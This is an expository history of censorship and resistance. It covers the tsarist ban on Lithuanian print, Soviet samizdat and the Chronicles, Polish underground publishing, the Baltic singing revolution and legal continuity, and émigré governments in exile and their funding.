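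By 1896 the governor of Kaunas was telling the tsar that the Cyrillic experiment had failed. He wanted to allow Latin letters under censorship, partly because a legal press would be easier to control than a foreign one. The education ministry resisted for years. In February 1903 Prince Pyotr Sviatopolk-Mirsky, the new governor-general in Vilna, called for an end to the ban, writing that "nowhere and never was literature created by governments". That July the education minister, Grigory Zenger, still saw no need to lift it. He thought ordinary Lithuanians needed only prayer books and calendars, and that educated ones would use anything more to spread separatism. The government lifted the ban in April 1904. Łossowski attributes the decision mainly to unrest in Russia and the new war with Japan, which made the government want quiet on its western border.

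The ban probably helped create the national movement it was meant to prevent, but only in some places. Merkys finds that nine districts accounted for 82% of the arrests, and that the most active districts also produced about four fifths of the 239 national activists whom the historian Miroslav Hroch counted. The books may have created activists, or places with many activists may have ordered more of them. In much of Vilna province, where priests used Polish in church, few people learned to read Lithuanian and the smuggled books had little influence. Russia also restricted printing in Belarusian and met much less resistance.

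### How samizdat multiplied

Lithuanian smugglers could get books from presses just across the border, but the Soviet border was much harder to cross. The Soviet government also owned every publishing house and kept duplicating machines under guard, so people turned to samizdat, texts they copied and passed on outside the censorship. *Samizdat* (Nathans, 2018) traces the word to the Moscow poet Nikolai Glazkov, who could not get his poems past the censors. In 1953 he typed and sewed his own volumes and named himself as publisher on the title page.

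To make samizdat, a typist stacked thin sheets of paper with carbon paper between them and hit the keys hard, though the lowest copies still came out faint. The typist gave the copies to friends, who might have only a night or two to read the text. Some friends typed their own set before passing it on. The New York Review of Books reports that stacks had up to fifteen sheets and that the state registered typewriters so it could trace a text to the typewriter's owner.

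Copies could multiply quickly. A Chronicle of Current Events' *The "Chronicle" in Russian* describes editors who typed six copies at a time and gave each to a trusted person who did the same. Suppose everyone does this for three rounds, but the police arrest one of the first six readers before she can retype her copy.

| Round | People typing | New copies without the arrest | Copies lost through the arrest |
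|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 6 |
| 3 | 36 | 216 | 36 |
| Total | 43 | 258 | 43 |

The network loses a sixth of its copies to the arrest. It would lose only seven copies if one of the 36 readers in the second round were arrested instead, and all of them if the editor were arrested at the start.

In practice, most readers didn't retype what they read. If each typing produces six copies, the number of new copies grows each round only if more than one reader in six retypes the text. If a third do, each round produces twice as many copies as the last, and the total after three rounds is 42. If only one in ten does, each round is smaller than the last, and the text stops spreading after about 15 copies. The police could therefore stop a text by making enough readers afraid to retype it, without catching everyone.

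Readers also knew little about the rest of the chain. In the example, a reader who talks can name the person who gave her the text and the six people she meant it for. The police must then persuade each of them to talk too. But an informer who received one copy could go on naming people for years.

Mistakes built up because each typist copied the previous typist's errors and added new ones. Unlike the scribes who copied Torah scrolls, samizdat typists had no common rules for catching errors. Other changes were deliberate. In an interview with Alfaro, Ann Komaromi, a scholar of samizdat, describes Russian versions of Leon Uris's novel *Exodus* that were a fraction of the original length. Jewish readers loved the story anyway. Readers of Mikhail Bulgakov's *The Master and Margarita* were more particular about the text, and restored passages that the official censors had cut.

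### The two Chronicles

The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya started *A Chronicle of Current Events* in Moscow in April 1968. It reported searches, arrests, trials and conditions in labour camps across the Soviet Union, with almost no comment. Readers with news told whoever had given them their copy, and that person passed it back up the chain to the editors. *Underground News in the USSR* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 2018) explains that readers were warned never to trace the chain, because anyone who asked who the editors were would look like a police informer.

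The network grew quickly. NeMoskva (2024) reports that the *Chronicle* carried news from 34 places within its first year and 233 within ten. The editors tried to confirm each report before using it, and University of Toronto Libraries' *About Samizdat* notes that they asked readers to retype carefully. A false report could have hurt the person it named and given prosecutors evidence of slander.

Copies reached the West in diplomatic mail and journalists' post. Amnesty International published an English edition from 1971, and foreign radio stations read issues aloud to Soviet listeners, so one typescript could reach far more people than the copies did.

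The Soviet authorities punished the editors harshly for this. A court sent Gorbanevskaya to psychiatric confinement, where she remained until 1972. That year the KGB, the Soviet security police, arrested two prominent dissidents, Pyotr Yakir and Viktor Krasin, and pressed them into denouncing the movement on television. The two men also passed on the KGB's threat to arrest someone for every new issue. The editors stopped publishing for about a year and a half. In May 1974, Sergei Kovalev, Tatyana Velikanova and Tatyana Khodorovich openly handed three delayed issues to foreign reporters, partly to make it harder for the KGB to blame others. A court sentenced Kovalev to seven years in labour camps and three in internal exile. Velikanova was later sent to a camp too, and Khodorovich had to emigrate.

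The *Chronicle* also took longer to appear. An issue dated December 1981 ran to 230 typed pages and did not reach Moscow readers until March 1983. At ten minutes a page, a reader would have needed about 38 hours to retype it. Publication ended after the police arrested the main editor, Yuri Shikhanovich, in November 1983. The Soviet state could thus shut down even the country's best-known underground periodical, though it took fifteen years.

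The *Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania* lasted longer. Priests and nuns produced 81 issues between 1972 and 1989. They reported on believers who lost their jobs, children mocked by teachers for going to church, and priests on trial. Priests gathered news from parishes, and couriers took issues to Moscow, where dissidents passed them to foreigners. The two publications also exchanged reports. In 1974 the KGB caught Nijolė Sadūnaitė, a nun, at her typewriter with an unfinished issue, and she spent three years in a camp and three in exile. The founding editor, the priest Sigitas Tamkevičius, went to a camp in 1983, but another priest took over as editor.

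Both publications faced the same KGB, so the Lithuanian one probably survived because the people who made it were easier to replace. Its editors could draw on clergy who already knew and trusted one another, and most Lithuanians sympathized with them. The Moscow editors depended on a small circle of intellectuals, and by 1983 the KGB had imprisoned or driven out most of them.

### Poland's underground publishers

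Poles could publish much more. In June 1976, the police beat and arrested workers protesting against higher food prices, and a group of intellectuals formed a committee to help them. At first its members also typed the bulletins they used to publicize what had happened, but within a year activists had obtained duplicating machines, some smuggled from the West.

The best-known underground publisher, NOWa (short for Independent Publishing House), started in 1977. Mirosław Chojecki, a chemist who had lost his job for political reasons, ran it much like a business. It paid printers and authors and spent the income from sales on paper and the next title. Its printers worked in borrowed flats and houses, sometimes for days without going outside, while other people bought the paper and delivered the books. NOWa published authors the censors banned, such as George Orwell and Czesław Miłosz, usually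 in runs of a few thousand copies.

According to Nathans, the periodical *Robotnik* ("The Worker") reached 70,000 copies in August 1980, the month of the strikes that created Solidarity. To produce that many, Soviet typists making six copies at a time would have had to type it nearly 12,000 times.

After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, it interned thousands of activists and confiscated much of their equipment. But the printers had already trained others, and new papers soon appeared. One of them, *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, came out almost every week until 1989, in print runs of up to 80,000 copies. Some printers used homemade silk-screen frames and mixed ink from washing paste. Historians differ on the totals for 1976 to 1989, but they generally count several thousand books and pamphlets and several thousand periodicals, many of them short-lived.

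Nobody knows exactly how many people read these publications, since few would have admitted it to a pollster. If ten people read each copy of *Robotnik* at its peak, it had 700,000 readers, or about 3% of Polish adults. Counting readers of other papers would raise the total, perhaps several times over, but most Poles probably did not read the underground press regularly.

Polish publishers took smaller risks than Soviet ones, which helps explain why Poland had so many. In June 1980 a court gave Chojecki a suspended sentence over a stolen duplicator, while Kovalev was in his sixth year of imprisonment. Poland's security service recruited people inside publishing groups and printed forged issues of underground papers to spread confusion, but Poles started new groups faster than it found them.

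### Books paid for by the CIA

Much of what underground publishers reprinted had come from abroad. From 1956 to 1991 the CIA secretly paid to send books and periodicals to eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Alfred Reisch's 2013 history of the programme puts the total at about ten million items. George Minden, a Romanian exile in New York, ran the programme for most of that time. His staff posted books in the names of real Western publishers and bookshops, and gave others to visitors from the East to take home. They judged what got through partly from recipients' thank-you letters. They sent political works, but also novels, dictionaries and art books, which censors were more likely to let in.

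Ten million items over 35 years is about 285,000 a year, or roughly one book or magazine for every 1,300 people in a region of well over 350 million. The programme concentrated on writers, academics, priests and libraries, who could lend a book to many others or translate it. Poland received an especially large share. Charlie English's *The CIA Book Club* (2025) describes how American money later also helped smuggle printing equipment to Polish publishers through émigrés such as the editors of *Kultura* in Paris. Many recipients did not know where the money came from.

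The secrecy helped communist governments argue, as they always had, that the opposition worked for foreign spies. But Poles chose what to print and took the risks themselves, and they had started before most of the money arrived.

### Did underground print help end communism?

The evidence is strongest for Poland. Nathans considers samizdat morally and practically vital there, but thinks it contributed only indirectly to the end of Soviet socialism. A typical Soviet samizdat text had between several hundred and many thousands of readers, in a country of more than 260 million. Stephen Kotkin, a historian of the Soviet Union, argues that communist governments in eastern Europe fell mainly because of debt and their leaders' loss of confidence, but he treats Poland as an exception because it had a large organized opposition.

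Printing also gave the Polish opposition practice in organizing. A newspaper with a print run of 70,000 needs people who can buy tonnes of paper without attracting attention, keep accounts and deliver on time. During the strikes of 1980, some of the same people printed the strikers' bulletins and trained workers to print them. In the Soviet Union, readers of typescripts learned to trust a few friends but had little chance to organize on a larger scale. Samizdat kept banned facts and books in circulation there until Gorbachev relaxed censorship in the late 1980s, when official magazines printed many of them for millions of readers.

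Physical copies were hard to control because the police had to find them one at a time. To seize every copy in the example above, they would have to identify and search 258 homes. A book also needs no power supply or further help from its publisher, creates no record of who reads it, and can be hidden for decades. The tools for making copies were hard to ban too, since offices needed typewriters and everyone needed paper. A government has none of these difficulties when it removes a text from a server it controls or has software search every message.

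Governments could still make copying much harder if they accepted the drawbacks. From 1983 Romania required people to register their typewriters with the police and supply a new sample of each machine's type every year. Romania produced very little samizdat, but people also feared its secret police so much that the typewriter law may have made little difference.

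## Song, public memory and legal continuity in the Baltic states

Songs were harder to control than typewriters, which Romania could register, because people could learn a song by hearing it. In Soviet-ruled Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, officials even organized festivals where huge crowds sang in their own languages. The claim to self-rule also stayed public through the anniversaries of events that the Soviet government wanted people to forget, and through some foreign governments' refusal to accept that the three states had ceased to exist.

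### What Soviet rule changed and what it kept

On 23 August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression treaty known as the Molotov-Ribbentrop pact, after their foreign ministers. Its secret protocols divided eastern Europe between the two countries, and a second agreement that September completed the Soviet share of the Baltic region. The Soviet Union made the three Baltic states accept Soviet military bases. In June 1940 it occupied them, and in July it held elections that allowed only one list of candidates. The new parliaments asked to join the Soviet Union, which annexed all three countries in August.

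The table gives common estimates for the two deportations that hit all three countries, and the share of each country's population that belonged to its main nationality. The prewar Lithuanian figure excludes Vilnius, which Poland then held.

| Country | Deported in June 1941 | Deported in March 1949 | Main nationality before the war | Main nationality in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 10,000 | 20,000 | 88% (1934) | 62% |
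| Latvia | 15,000 | 42,000 | 76% (1935) | 52% |
| Lithuania | 17,000 | 32,000 | 84% (1923) | 80% |

Lithuania lost about 40,000 people in a separate deportation in May 1948. *Illegal Annexation and State Continuity*, by the Estonian lawyer Mälksoo (2022), gives a figure of nearly 100,000 deportees for June 1941 alone, which is more than twice the usual total and looks too high. The 1949 operation was meant to push farmers into collective farms and cut off supplies to armed partisans. Most of those deported were women and children. Many survivors came home after Stalin's death in 1953.

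Settlement changed the population more than deportation did. Workers, soldiers and retired officers arrived from Russia and other republics, drawn by new factories and military bases. By Mälksoo's figures, the number of residents in Estonia who were not ethnic Estonians rose from about 23,000 in 1945 to about 600,000 in 1989. The authorities would not let Estonians who had been evacuated from the border city of Narva return home, and gave the housing there to people from Russia. Fewer settlers went to Lithuania. Mälksoo suggests that Lithuanian communists resisted Moscow's plans more successfully, though Lithuania also had more spare farm workers to staff new factories.

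Russian became the language of the army, the railways and many offices. Settlers could live entirely in Russian, and in 1989 only about one in seven Russians in Estonia had a command of Estonian. In the late 1970s the government began to expand Russian teaching, including in kindergartens. Students demonstrated in Tallinn in 1980, and 40 Estonian intellectuals defended their language in an open letter that the newspapers would not print.

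But the Soviet system also preserved national institutions and languages. Each nationality had a republic with its own name, borders and legislature, and its members could study in their own language from primary school to university. The republics had academies of sciences, publishing houses and theatres. Estonia even had a foreign ministry, although it employed only four people in 1962. In terms of the transmission model, most adults who taught Estonian children were still Estonians. In 1989, more than 95% of Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians in their own republics still gave their national language as their mother tongue. Latvians kept their language even as they became barely a majority in their own country, whereas Ireland, which had no comparable arrangement, lost its language in the nineteenth century.

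### How a permitted festival carried a forbidden idea

Estonians held their first national song festival in Tartu in 1869. The organizers officially presented this national gathering as a celebration of an imperial anniversary, the end of serfdom under the tsars. Latvians held their first festival in 1873 and Lithuanians in 1924.

Months before a festival, choirs in towns, schools and workplaces began learning the same songs, which they then sang together on one enormous stage in the capital. This gave people across the country a common repertoire, and it meant that almost every district continued to have a conductor and singers who knew one another. Brüggemann and Kasekamp (2014), in *Singing oneself into a nation*, call the festivals a powerful ritual of political mobilization.

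The Soviet government wanted the festivals to be national in form and socialist in content, so choirs sang about Lenin and the friendship of peoples but also performed folk songs and songs about the homeland. In *The Estonian Festival of Song and Dance*, von Geldern explains that officials could take "homeland" to mean the Soviet Union, while the audience understood it to mean Estonia. Singers didn't have to say anything illegal, and if questioned later, they could point to the approved programme.

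At the first postwar festival, in 1947, the composer Gustav Ernesaks presented a new setting of Lydia Koidula's nineteenth-century poem "My Fatherland Is My Love". According to Lossi 36's *May Music be Your Weapon*, most of the programme was traditional, partly because old patriotic songs against the Germans suited Soviet propaganda. Officials were much stricter in 1950, when they filled the programme with praise for the Party and its leader and dropped Ernesaks's song, which people went on singing in private. Many talented musicians were in prison at the time, according to 4liberty.eu.

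The centennial festival of 1969 is the most famous case of open defiance. By common estimates, more than 25,000 people performed and well over 100,000 listened, or at least one in eight ethnic Estonians. The Northern Voices' *Isamaa ilu hoieldes* describes choirs singing "My Fatherland Is My Love" against Soviet orders. In the popular version, the crowd refused to leave without singing it again, officials had a brass band try to drown them out, and Ernesaks eventually came up to conduct. Much of this story comes from memories recorded after independence, and by some accounts choirs had sung the song at festivals since 1960. In 1985, Latvian singers and listeners similarly insisted on "Castle of Light", a song about a sunken castle that rises again, and on having the conductor whom officials had passed over.

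The singing let people see how many others shared their feelings, much as the pope's visit did for Poles in 1979. But no independence movement followed in 1969, and the next festivals still included songs about Lenin. The government may have tolerated the festivals partly because they let people express national feeling without making any demands.

In June 1988 the singing no longer had an approved programme. After an evening event in Tallinn's old town, young people walked to the festival grounds and sang until morning, and tens of thousands returned on the following nights. Rock musicians led new patriotic songs, and people waved the blue, black and white flag of independent Estonia, which they could have been jailed for displaying a few years earlier. The artist Heinz Valk called it a "singing revolution". At a rally on the same grounds that September, speakers called for independence.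 Nobody counted the crowd, but the usual estimate is 300,000 people, which would be nearly a third of all ethnic Estonians.

### From rivers to secret protocols

The first large protests of the period were about the environment, which was safer to discuss than the events of 1940. In 1986 Latvians began a letter-writing campaign against a planned dam on the river Daugava, and Moscow cancelled the dam the next year. In 1987 Estonians campaigned against new phosphorite mines, which they feared would pollute the groundwater and also bring in thousands more workers from other republics. The government shelved this plan too, and people learned that they could force it to back down.

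Others gathered on forbidden anniversaries, in what became known as calendar demonstrations. On 14 June 1987 a small Latvian group called Helsinki-86 laid flowers at Riga's Freedom Monument for those deported in 1941. Demonstrations followed in all three capitals on 23 August, the anniversary of the pact. These protests needed little organizing because families already knew the dates, and people could guess when and where to meet without seeing a leaflet. The police also knew, but blocking off a monument drew attention to the anniversary. The Vilnius demonstration on 23 August 1987 drew only a few hundred people, but well over 100,000 came to a rally there a year later.

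The demonstrators wanted the Soviet government to publish the secret protocols. Forty-five Baltic citizens had made the same demand in a public appeal in 1979, and courts later imprisoned several of them. The West had known the text since the 1940s from German copies, but the Soviet Union denied that the protocols existed. The protocols contradicted the official history of 1940, which many Estonians already disbelieved, and could be used to make a legal argument from what people had heard at home.

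For the pact's fiftieth anniversary, on 23 August 1989, the three national movements organized the Baltic Way, a human chain through Tallinn, Riga and Vilnius. According to the presentation *The Baltic Way* (2014), local branches sent participants to assigned places along the route. Latvians Online (2009) puts the crowd at between one and two million people, while DW's *30 years ago* (2019) gives two million out of a population of about eight million.

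The length of the chain isn't enough to determine how many people took part. Sources put it at 600 to 670 kilometres, which would have needed only 400,000 to 450,000 people standing one every metre and a half. A million could have taken part if people stood two or three deep in many places, as photographs show they did. If nearly all participants were Estonians, Latvians or Lithuanians, a million would be about one in five people of those nationalities, and two million nearly two in five.

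Moscow did not use force against the chain, though the Communist Party leadership soon warned that nationalists were leading the Baltic peoples towards disaster. In December 1989 the Soviet parliament acknowledged the secret protocols and declared them void from the moment of signing. It did not accept that the annexation had been illegal, but the illegality had become much harder to deny.

### States that still existed in law

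On 23 July 1940, the acting American secretary of state, Sumner Welles, condemned the "devious processes" by which a powerful neighbour was destroying the three Baltic republics. The Welles Declaration, as his statement is known, applied a policy that the United States had adopted in 1932, when it refused to recognise Japan's conquest of Manchuria. Under this policy, a state can't gain legal title to land by seizing it unlawfully. If the seizure is void, the occupied state continues to exist in law, even when it controls no territory.

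Other governments took very different positions. Mälksoo distinguishes recognition in law, accepting that a ruler has a right to a territory, from recognition in fact, accepting only that the ruler controls it.

| Position on the annexation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Recognised it neither in law nor in fact | United States, Ireland, the Vatican |
| Recognised it in fact but not in law | Britain, France, Canada, West Germany |
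| Recognised it in law | Sweden, New Zealand, Spain from 1977 |
| Took no formal position | Finland |

Australia recognised the annexation in 1974, but its next government withdrew recognition the following year. Clinton (2010) said in *Statement by U.S. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton on 70th Anniversary* that more than 50 countries had followed the American policy. Mälksoo thinks such counts may be exaggerated, since they depend on how one interprets states' behaviour. Many countries, including most of those that became independent after 1945, never commented.

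Refusing to recognize the Soviet annexation required little of Western governments. President Roosevelt joked to Stalin in 1943 that he did not intend to go to war over the Baltic states. In 1968 Britain used Baltic gold held in London to settle financial claims with the Soviet Union, although it returned an equivalent amount after 1991. One Estonian critic whom Mälksoo cites asked how many people nonrecognition had saved from deportation to Siberia. It probably saved none, but it allowed Baltic diplomats to keep a few legations open and stopped the annexation from becoming a settled legal fact.

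### Restoration instead of secession

The doctrine became much more useful once people in the Baltic states could act on it. A Soviet law of April 1990 allowed a republic to leave only if two thirds of its eligible voters agreed, and then only after a transition of up to five years. Baltic politicians compared this to asking someone who had never willingly married to discuss a divorce, arguing that their countries had not joined the Soviet Union willingly and so had no need to negotiate leaving it.

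This argument may have spared Estonia and Latvia a defeat. In March 1991 both held votes on independence in which Soviet-era settlers could take part. About 78% of voters in Estonia and 75% in Latvia said yes, on turnouts of 83% and 88%. That means only about 65% of eligible voters in each country voted yes, just short of the Soviet threshold.

Lithuania declared its independence restored on 11 March 1990. It briefly reinstated its 1938 constitution to show that the old state had never ended. Estonia and Latvia announced transitions to restored independence that spring, and completed them in August 1991 during a failed coup in Moscow. In all three countries, the legislatures that declared the occupation unlawful had been set up under Soviet law.

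Many Estonians and Latvians did not trust those legislatures, because settlers had helped to elect them. Volunteers therefore used the principle of legal continuity to define a separate electorate. They registered people who had been citizens in 1940, along with their descendants, and held elections to a Citizens' Congress in each country. The idea in Estonia came from a newspaper article by a pensioner, Harald Tillemann. Mälksoo cites an estimate that about 90% of Estonian citizens of voting age took part.

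Iceland was the first to respond, confirming in February 1991 that its 1922 recognition of Lithuania was still in force. After the coup, most Western governments restored diplomatic relations with the three countries instead of recognising them as new states. The Soviet Union recognised their independence on 6 September 1991. They joined the United Nations on 17 September (Lithuania.lt, 2026). They refused to take on Soviet treaties or a share of the Soviet debt, and some of their prewar agreements came back into use, such as visa-free travel between Estonia and Britain.

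### The settlers

If the old states had never ended, their citizenship was still in force. In 1992 Estonia gave automatic citizenship only to people who had held it before the occupation in June 1940 and to their descendants. Ethnic Russians from prewar families qualified, but people who had arrived later, and their children, had to apply. Applicants had to live in Estonia for two years, counted from March 1990 at the earliest, then wait another year and show that they knew Estonian. As a result, almost no settlers could vote in the 1992 parliamentary election, and all 101 members elected were ethnic Estonians. Latvia adopted the same principle but did not pass a full naturalization law until 1994. Lithuania, which had far fewer settlers, let nearly all permanent residents choose citizenship.

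When the Soviet Union dissolved, roughly a third of Estonia's residents and nearly 30% of Latvia's were left without citizenship of any existing state. Russia called the two countries' citizenship laws discriminatory, and some Western lawyers and human rights groups also objected. In 1995 the United Nations Human Rights Committee criticized Estonia for imposing too many conditions on citizenship and making its language test too strict. Many of these residents had been born in the country and taught in Soviet schools that it had joined the Soviet Union voluntarily, and some had supported independence.

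Defenders of the laws argued that an occupier must not be able to change a country's electorate by moving in its own people. The American lawyer John Quigley pointed to Austria, which did not give citizenship after 1945 to Germans who had settled there under Nazi rule. Mälksoo replies that the Nazi annexation lasted only seven years and brought far fewer settlers, and that human rights law had developed since. International bodies mostly accepted that Estonia and Latvia need not grant citizenship automatically, but pressed them to make it easier to obtain. Estonia relaxed its language test and Latvia dropped its annual quotas. By the early 2020s, the share of people without citizenship had fallen to about 5% in Estonia and 10% in Latvia, as people naturalized, emigrated, died or took Russian passports.

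The language tests reversed the Soviet arrangement, in which Estonians had to learn Russian but Russians rarely learned Estonian. The tests may have helped protect a language with about a million speakers, but many Russian speakers concluded from them that the restored state did not accept them as its own. Fouka's work on schools suggests that such treatment can discourage people from assimilating into the majority.

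### Gorbachev and the short occupation

Estonians had the songs and the memories in 1969, and the students of 1980 were determined, but neither group could organize openly. That changed only after Mikhail Gorbachev loosened censorship and stopped imprisoning people for most kinds of peaceful dissent. He still opposed Baltic independence, and in January 1991 Soviet forces killed 14 people in Vilnius and several more in Riga. But he did not follow the killings with mass arrests, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's leader, sided with the Baltic governments. A former Russian ambassador to Estonia later said that Estonians should thank Russia for their freedom. Mälksoo takes seriously the possibility that the goodwill of Russian democrats mattered more than international law.

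Legal continuity was not essential for leaving the Soviet Union, because all fifteen of its republics became independent in 1991. Georgia also claimed to be restoring an earlier state, that of 1918 to 1921, and became independent even though other governments did not accept the claim. Being a union republic seems to have mattered more. Chechnya, which was only a region within Russia, also declared independence in 1991, but no major government recognised it, and Russia later retook it by force. The Soviet Union had given the Baltic peoples borders and legislatures that made it much easier for them to leave.

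The occupation also lasted only two generations, so many people still remembered independence. Most Estonians and Latvians still passed on their languages, so another fifty years of occupation might have threatened their majorities before it threatened their languages. Latvians made up 53.7% of Latvia's population in 1979 and 52% in 1989. At that rate they would have become a minority in about 2001. Estonians would have followed in about 2025, although settlement was already slowing and might have stopped by itself.

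## Émigré communities and governments in exile

Throughout the Soviet occupation, a consul general in New York served as Estonia's official representative in the eyes of the United States. Exiles like him could publish without a censor, hold an office that foreign governments recognized, raise money openly, and send words and people back across the border. People at home could do these things only in secret, if at all. But exiles grow old, and their children usually grow up speaking another language.

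### Poets and emissaries in Paris

After Russia crushed the Polish rising of 1830–1831, up to 10,000 people left in what Poles call the Great Emigration. Most were officers and other nobles, and most settled in France. In 1834 the poet Adam Mickiewicz published *Pan Tadeusz* in Paris. This affectionate poem about quarrelling country gentry in Lithuania became the Polish national epic. Juliusz Słowacki also wrote most of his plays and poems abroad. Travellers smuggled such books into partitioned Poland, where parents and secret schools later taught from them.

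The exiles could not agree on how to restore Poland. Prince Adam Czartoryski and his circle hoped for help from Britain and France. The Polish Democratic Society thought the 1830 rising had failed because its noble leaders never freed the serfs, and it sent emissaries home to prepare another. Prussian police arrested the intended commander, Ludwik Mierosławski, shortly before it was due to begin in February 1846. In Galicia, the peasants whom the emissaries had hoped to win over killed nobles instead. Fifteen years in France had probably made it harder for the exiles to judge the mood of Polish villages, though nobles who lived next to those peasants misjudged it too.

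### *Kultura* and Radio Free Europe

Jerzy Giedroyc founded the monthly *Kultura* in 1947 and edited it, mostly from a house outside Paris, until he died in 2000. He printed only a few thousand copies of most issues, but his authors included Czesław Miłosz and Witold Gombrowicz. *Kultura*'s writers wanted Poles to give up their claim to Vilnius and Lwów, which Poland had held before the war, and to support independence for Lithuania and Ukraine. Other Poles would not print these ideas, because censors in Warsaw could not permit an argument for breaking up the Soviet Union and exile politicians in London would not give up the prewar border. In December 1991 Poland became one of the first two countries to recognize independent Ukraine, and many of the Poles who shaped that policy had read Giedroyc.

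Getting *Kultura* into Poland was dangerous. In 1970 a Warsaw court sent five people to prison for a scheme to carry its publications over the Tatra mountains.

Radio Free Europe, an American station in Munich staffed by exiles, reached far more people. The CIA secretly funded it until the early 1970s. In 1954 Józef Światło, a senior Polish secret policeman who had fled to the West, revealed in its broadcasts details of torture and the private lives of Party leaders. The Polish government broke up the security ministry that December, partly because of the scandal.

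Researchers estimated the audience by interviewing eastern Europeans who were visiting the West. By common estimates, 40 to 65% of Polish adults listened in a typical week, depending on the year, with the highest figures in the early 1980s. Travellers were probably more interested in the West than people who stayed at home, and the researchers could only partly correct for this. But secret polls by communist governments, which historians saw after 1989, also showed large audiences.

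Those governments tried to jam the station by broadcasting noise on its frequencies. During the Poznań riots of June 1956, a crowd threw jamming equipment off a roof, and Poland stopped jamming from its own territory later that year. Transmitters in neighbouring countries continued to jam the Polish programmes intermittently until January 1988. The Soviet Union stopped jamming broadcasts in its own languages that November. Jamming worked better in cities than in the countryside, so some people took their radios out of town.

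### Who paid the Baltic diplomats?

When money from Tallinn stopped arriving in July 1940, Estonia's consul general, Johannes Kaiv, had $4,525 in his safe, enough for about two months. In *The Price of Continuity*, Kangro (2023) uses the consulate's archive to show how it funded itself for the next half-century.

Estonian ship captains paid to keep the consulate open at first. Kaiv was leading their defence against Soviet attempts to seize their ships through American courts. By early 1941 the captains were running out of money, and the consulate was close to eviction. In April Congress passed a law that let the secretary of state give foreign representatives access to their countries' property in the United States. The American government had frozen Estonian bank deposits of about $2.48 million to keep them from the Soviet Union, and it now allowed Kaiv to spend $35,000 of this a year.

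At that rate the money would have lasted about 70 years. But Kaiv gave $250,000 to help refugees in 1945, and inflation raised his costs. He and his successor, Ernst Jaakson, also left much of the money uninvested, against the Federal Reserve's advice. By the 1980s the consulate needed $180,000 a year. The original deposits ran out in 1987, and Jaakson had to borrow $185,000 from his Latvian colleague, Anatols Dinbergs. A court then awarded him nearly $1.1 million that had belonged to a prewar Estonian bank. About 2.6 tonnes of Estonian gold lay in New York throughout, but the Swiss-based bank that controlled it would not release it.

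In *Baltic Tale*, Longo, an American diplomat who handled Baltic affairs at the State Department in the late 1970s, recalls a more orderly solution. He spent a year persuading Dinbergs to sell some of Latvia's gold each year so that the proceeds could be invested to support all three countries' missions. Longo did not want the United States to fund the missions directly, because Moscow could then have called the diplomats American puppets. His account is compatible with Kangro's if Estonia drew on Latvian money only after its own had run out.

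The Baltic diplomats were hard to replace. Most missions cut their staff to one or two people, according to *Keli pastebėjimai apie Baltijos šalių diplomatų santykius su JAV valstybės departamentu* (Petraitytė-Briedienė, 2016), a study of the diplomats' dealings with Washington. When a diplomat died, his colleagues could at first bring in someone from a mission that had closed elsewhere. After the Latvian minister in Washington died in 1948, an internal U.S. State Department recommendation was to accept a successor, but only at the lower rank of chargé d'affaires. A later department memorandum, *Termination of Baltic State Representation* (1966), proposed phasing out support for the missions.

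By about 1980 all three heads of mission were elderly, and no trained Baltic diplomats remained to succeed them. Longo arranged for them to nominate people from the émigré communities, and Jaakson hired a younger consul in 1982. Jaakson, who had joined the Estonian foreign service as a 14-year-old errand boy in 1919, was still in office when the occupation ended in 1991.

### The last president in London

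Poland's government in exile formed in France in 1939 and moved to London the next year. It commanded an army, navy and air force that fought alongside Britain. But in July 1945 Britain and the United States recognized the communist-led government in Warsaw instead, and the exiles had to give up their embassy. They still claimed to be Poland's government, but unlike the Baltic diplomats, they had recognition from hardly any other country.

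The exiles also split. In 1954 President August Zaleski refused to step down when his seven-year term ended, and his opponents set up a rival leadership that lasted until after his death in 1972. The last president, Ryszard Kaczorowski, was almost 70 when he took office in July 1989. His predecessor had just died of a heart attack in a London street, according to Gariwo's *Ryszard Kaczorowski*.

On 22 December 1990 Kaczorowski handed the prewar presidential insignia to Lech Wałęsa, the former leader of Solidarity, whom Poles had just elected president. The political scientist Alberska interprets this as an acknowledgement that the new republic continued the prewar one. The handover also let Wałęsa present himself as the heir of Poland's prewar presidents rather than of the communist general Wojciech Jaruzelski, whom he was replacing.

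Rzegocki, then Poland's ambassador in London, writes in *A Residence to Remember* (2020) that Poland's success since 1990 would have been impossible without the government in exile. That is hard to believe, since Solidarity and its negotiations with the Communist Party brought about the free elections, and the exiled ministers in London had no part in either. The other Polish institutions in exile probably mattered more, because people at home could at least read *Kultura* and listen to the radio.

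### Money from America

Polish Americans had two large rival organizations by 1901. One put the Catholic faith first. The other, the Polish National Alliance, put independence first and at first also welcomed Jews and Protestants. Blejwas's *American Polonia and the School Strike in Września* describes how the two cooperated to support the families in the Września school strike. On 26 January 1902 about 25,000 people attended meetings in five Chicago parishes. Newspapers printed donors' names next to gifts as small as five cents.

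Polish Americans raised more than $10,000. That was about half a cent each if there were 1.9 million of them, as a priest estimated at the time, or nearly three cents each if the American count of 383,595 was right. A call to boycott German goods failed because people kept buying from local shopkeepers. The campaign may have done more for the donors than for Września. Speakers used the strike to warn parents that their own children were losing Polish, and Blejwas thinks the affair made many immigrants more aware of Poland as their nation. During the First World War, more than 20,000 volunteers from North America joined a Polish army in France, and many of them later fought in Poland.

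Irish Americans had already funded the Fenians and the Land League when Éamon de Valera came to the United States in June 1919 to raise a loan. He was president of the Dáil, the parliament that Irish republicans had set up in Dublin. The United States did not recognize their republic, so his lawyers devised certificates that buyers could exchange for bonds if it ever gained recognition. The cheapest cost $10. The first issue, in 1920, raised about $5.1 million from more than 250,000 people, roughly four times as much as the Dáil collected in Ireland, where Britain had banned the loan.

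About half the American money was still in New York when the fighting with Britain ended in 1921. The Irish then fought a civil war over the treaty, and both sides claimed the money. In 1927 a New York court ordered it returned to the subscribers. De Valera had also fallen out with the leading Irish-American organizers, John Devoy and Daniel Cohalan, over who should direct the campaign in America, and had founded a rival organization.

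### Why exile communities fade

In the transmission model, exiles' children are in the same position as a very small minority. Their parents may work hard to teach them, but almost everyone else they meet belongs to the majority, which usually treats them well enough that they have little reason to resist assimilation. The sociologist Richard Alba studied American children whose grandparents or earlier ancestors had been immigrants. In the 2000 census, 71% of those with Mexican ancestry spoke only English at home, as did around nine in ten in several Asian groups. Spanish probably lasted longer because continuing immigration gave children more people to speak it with.

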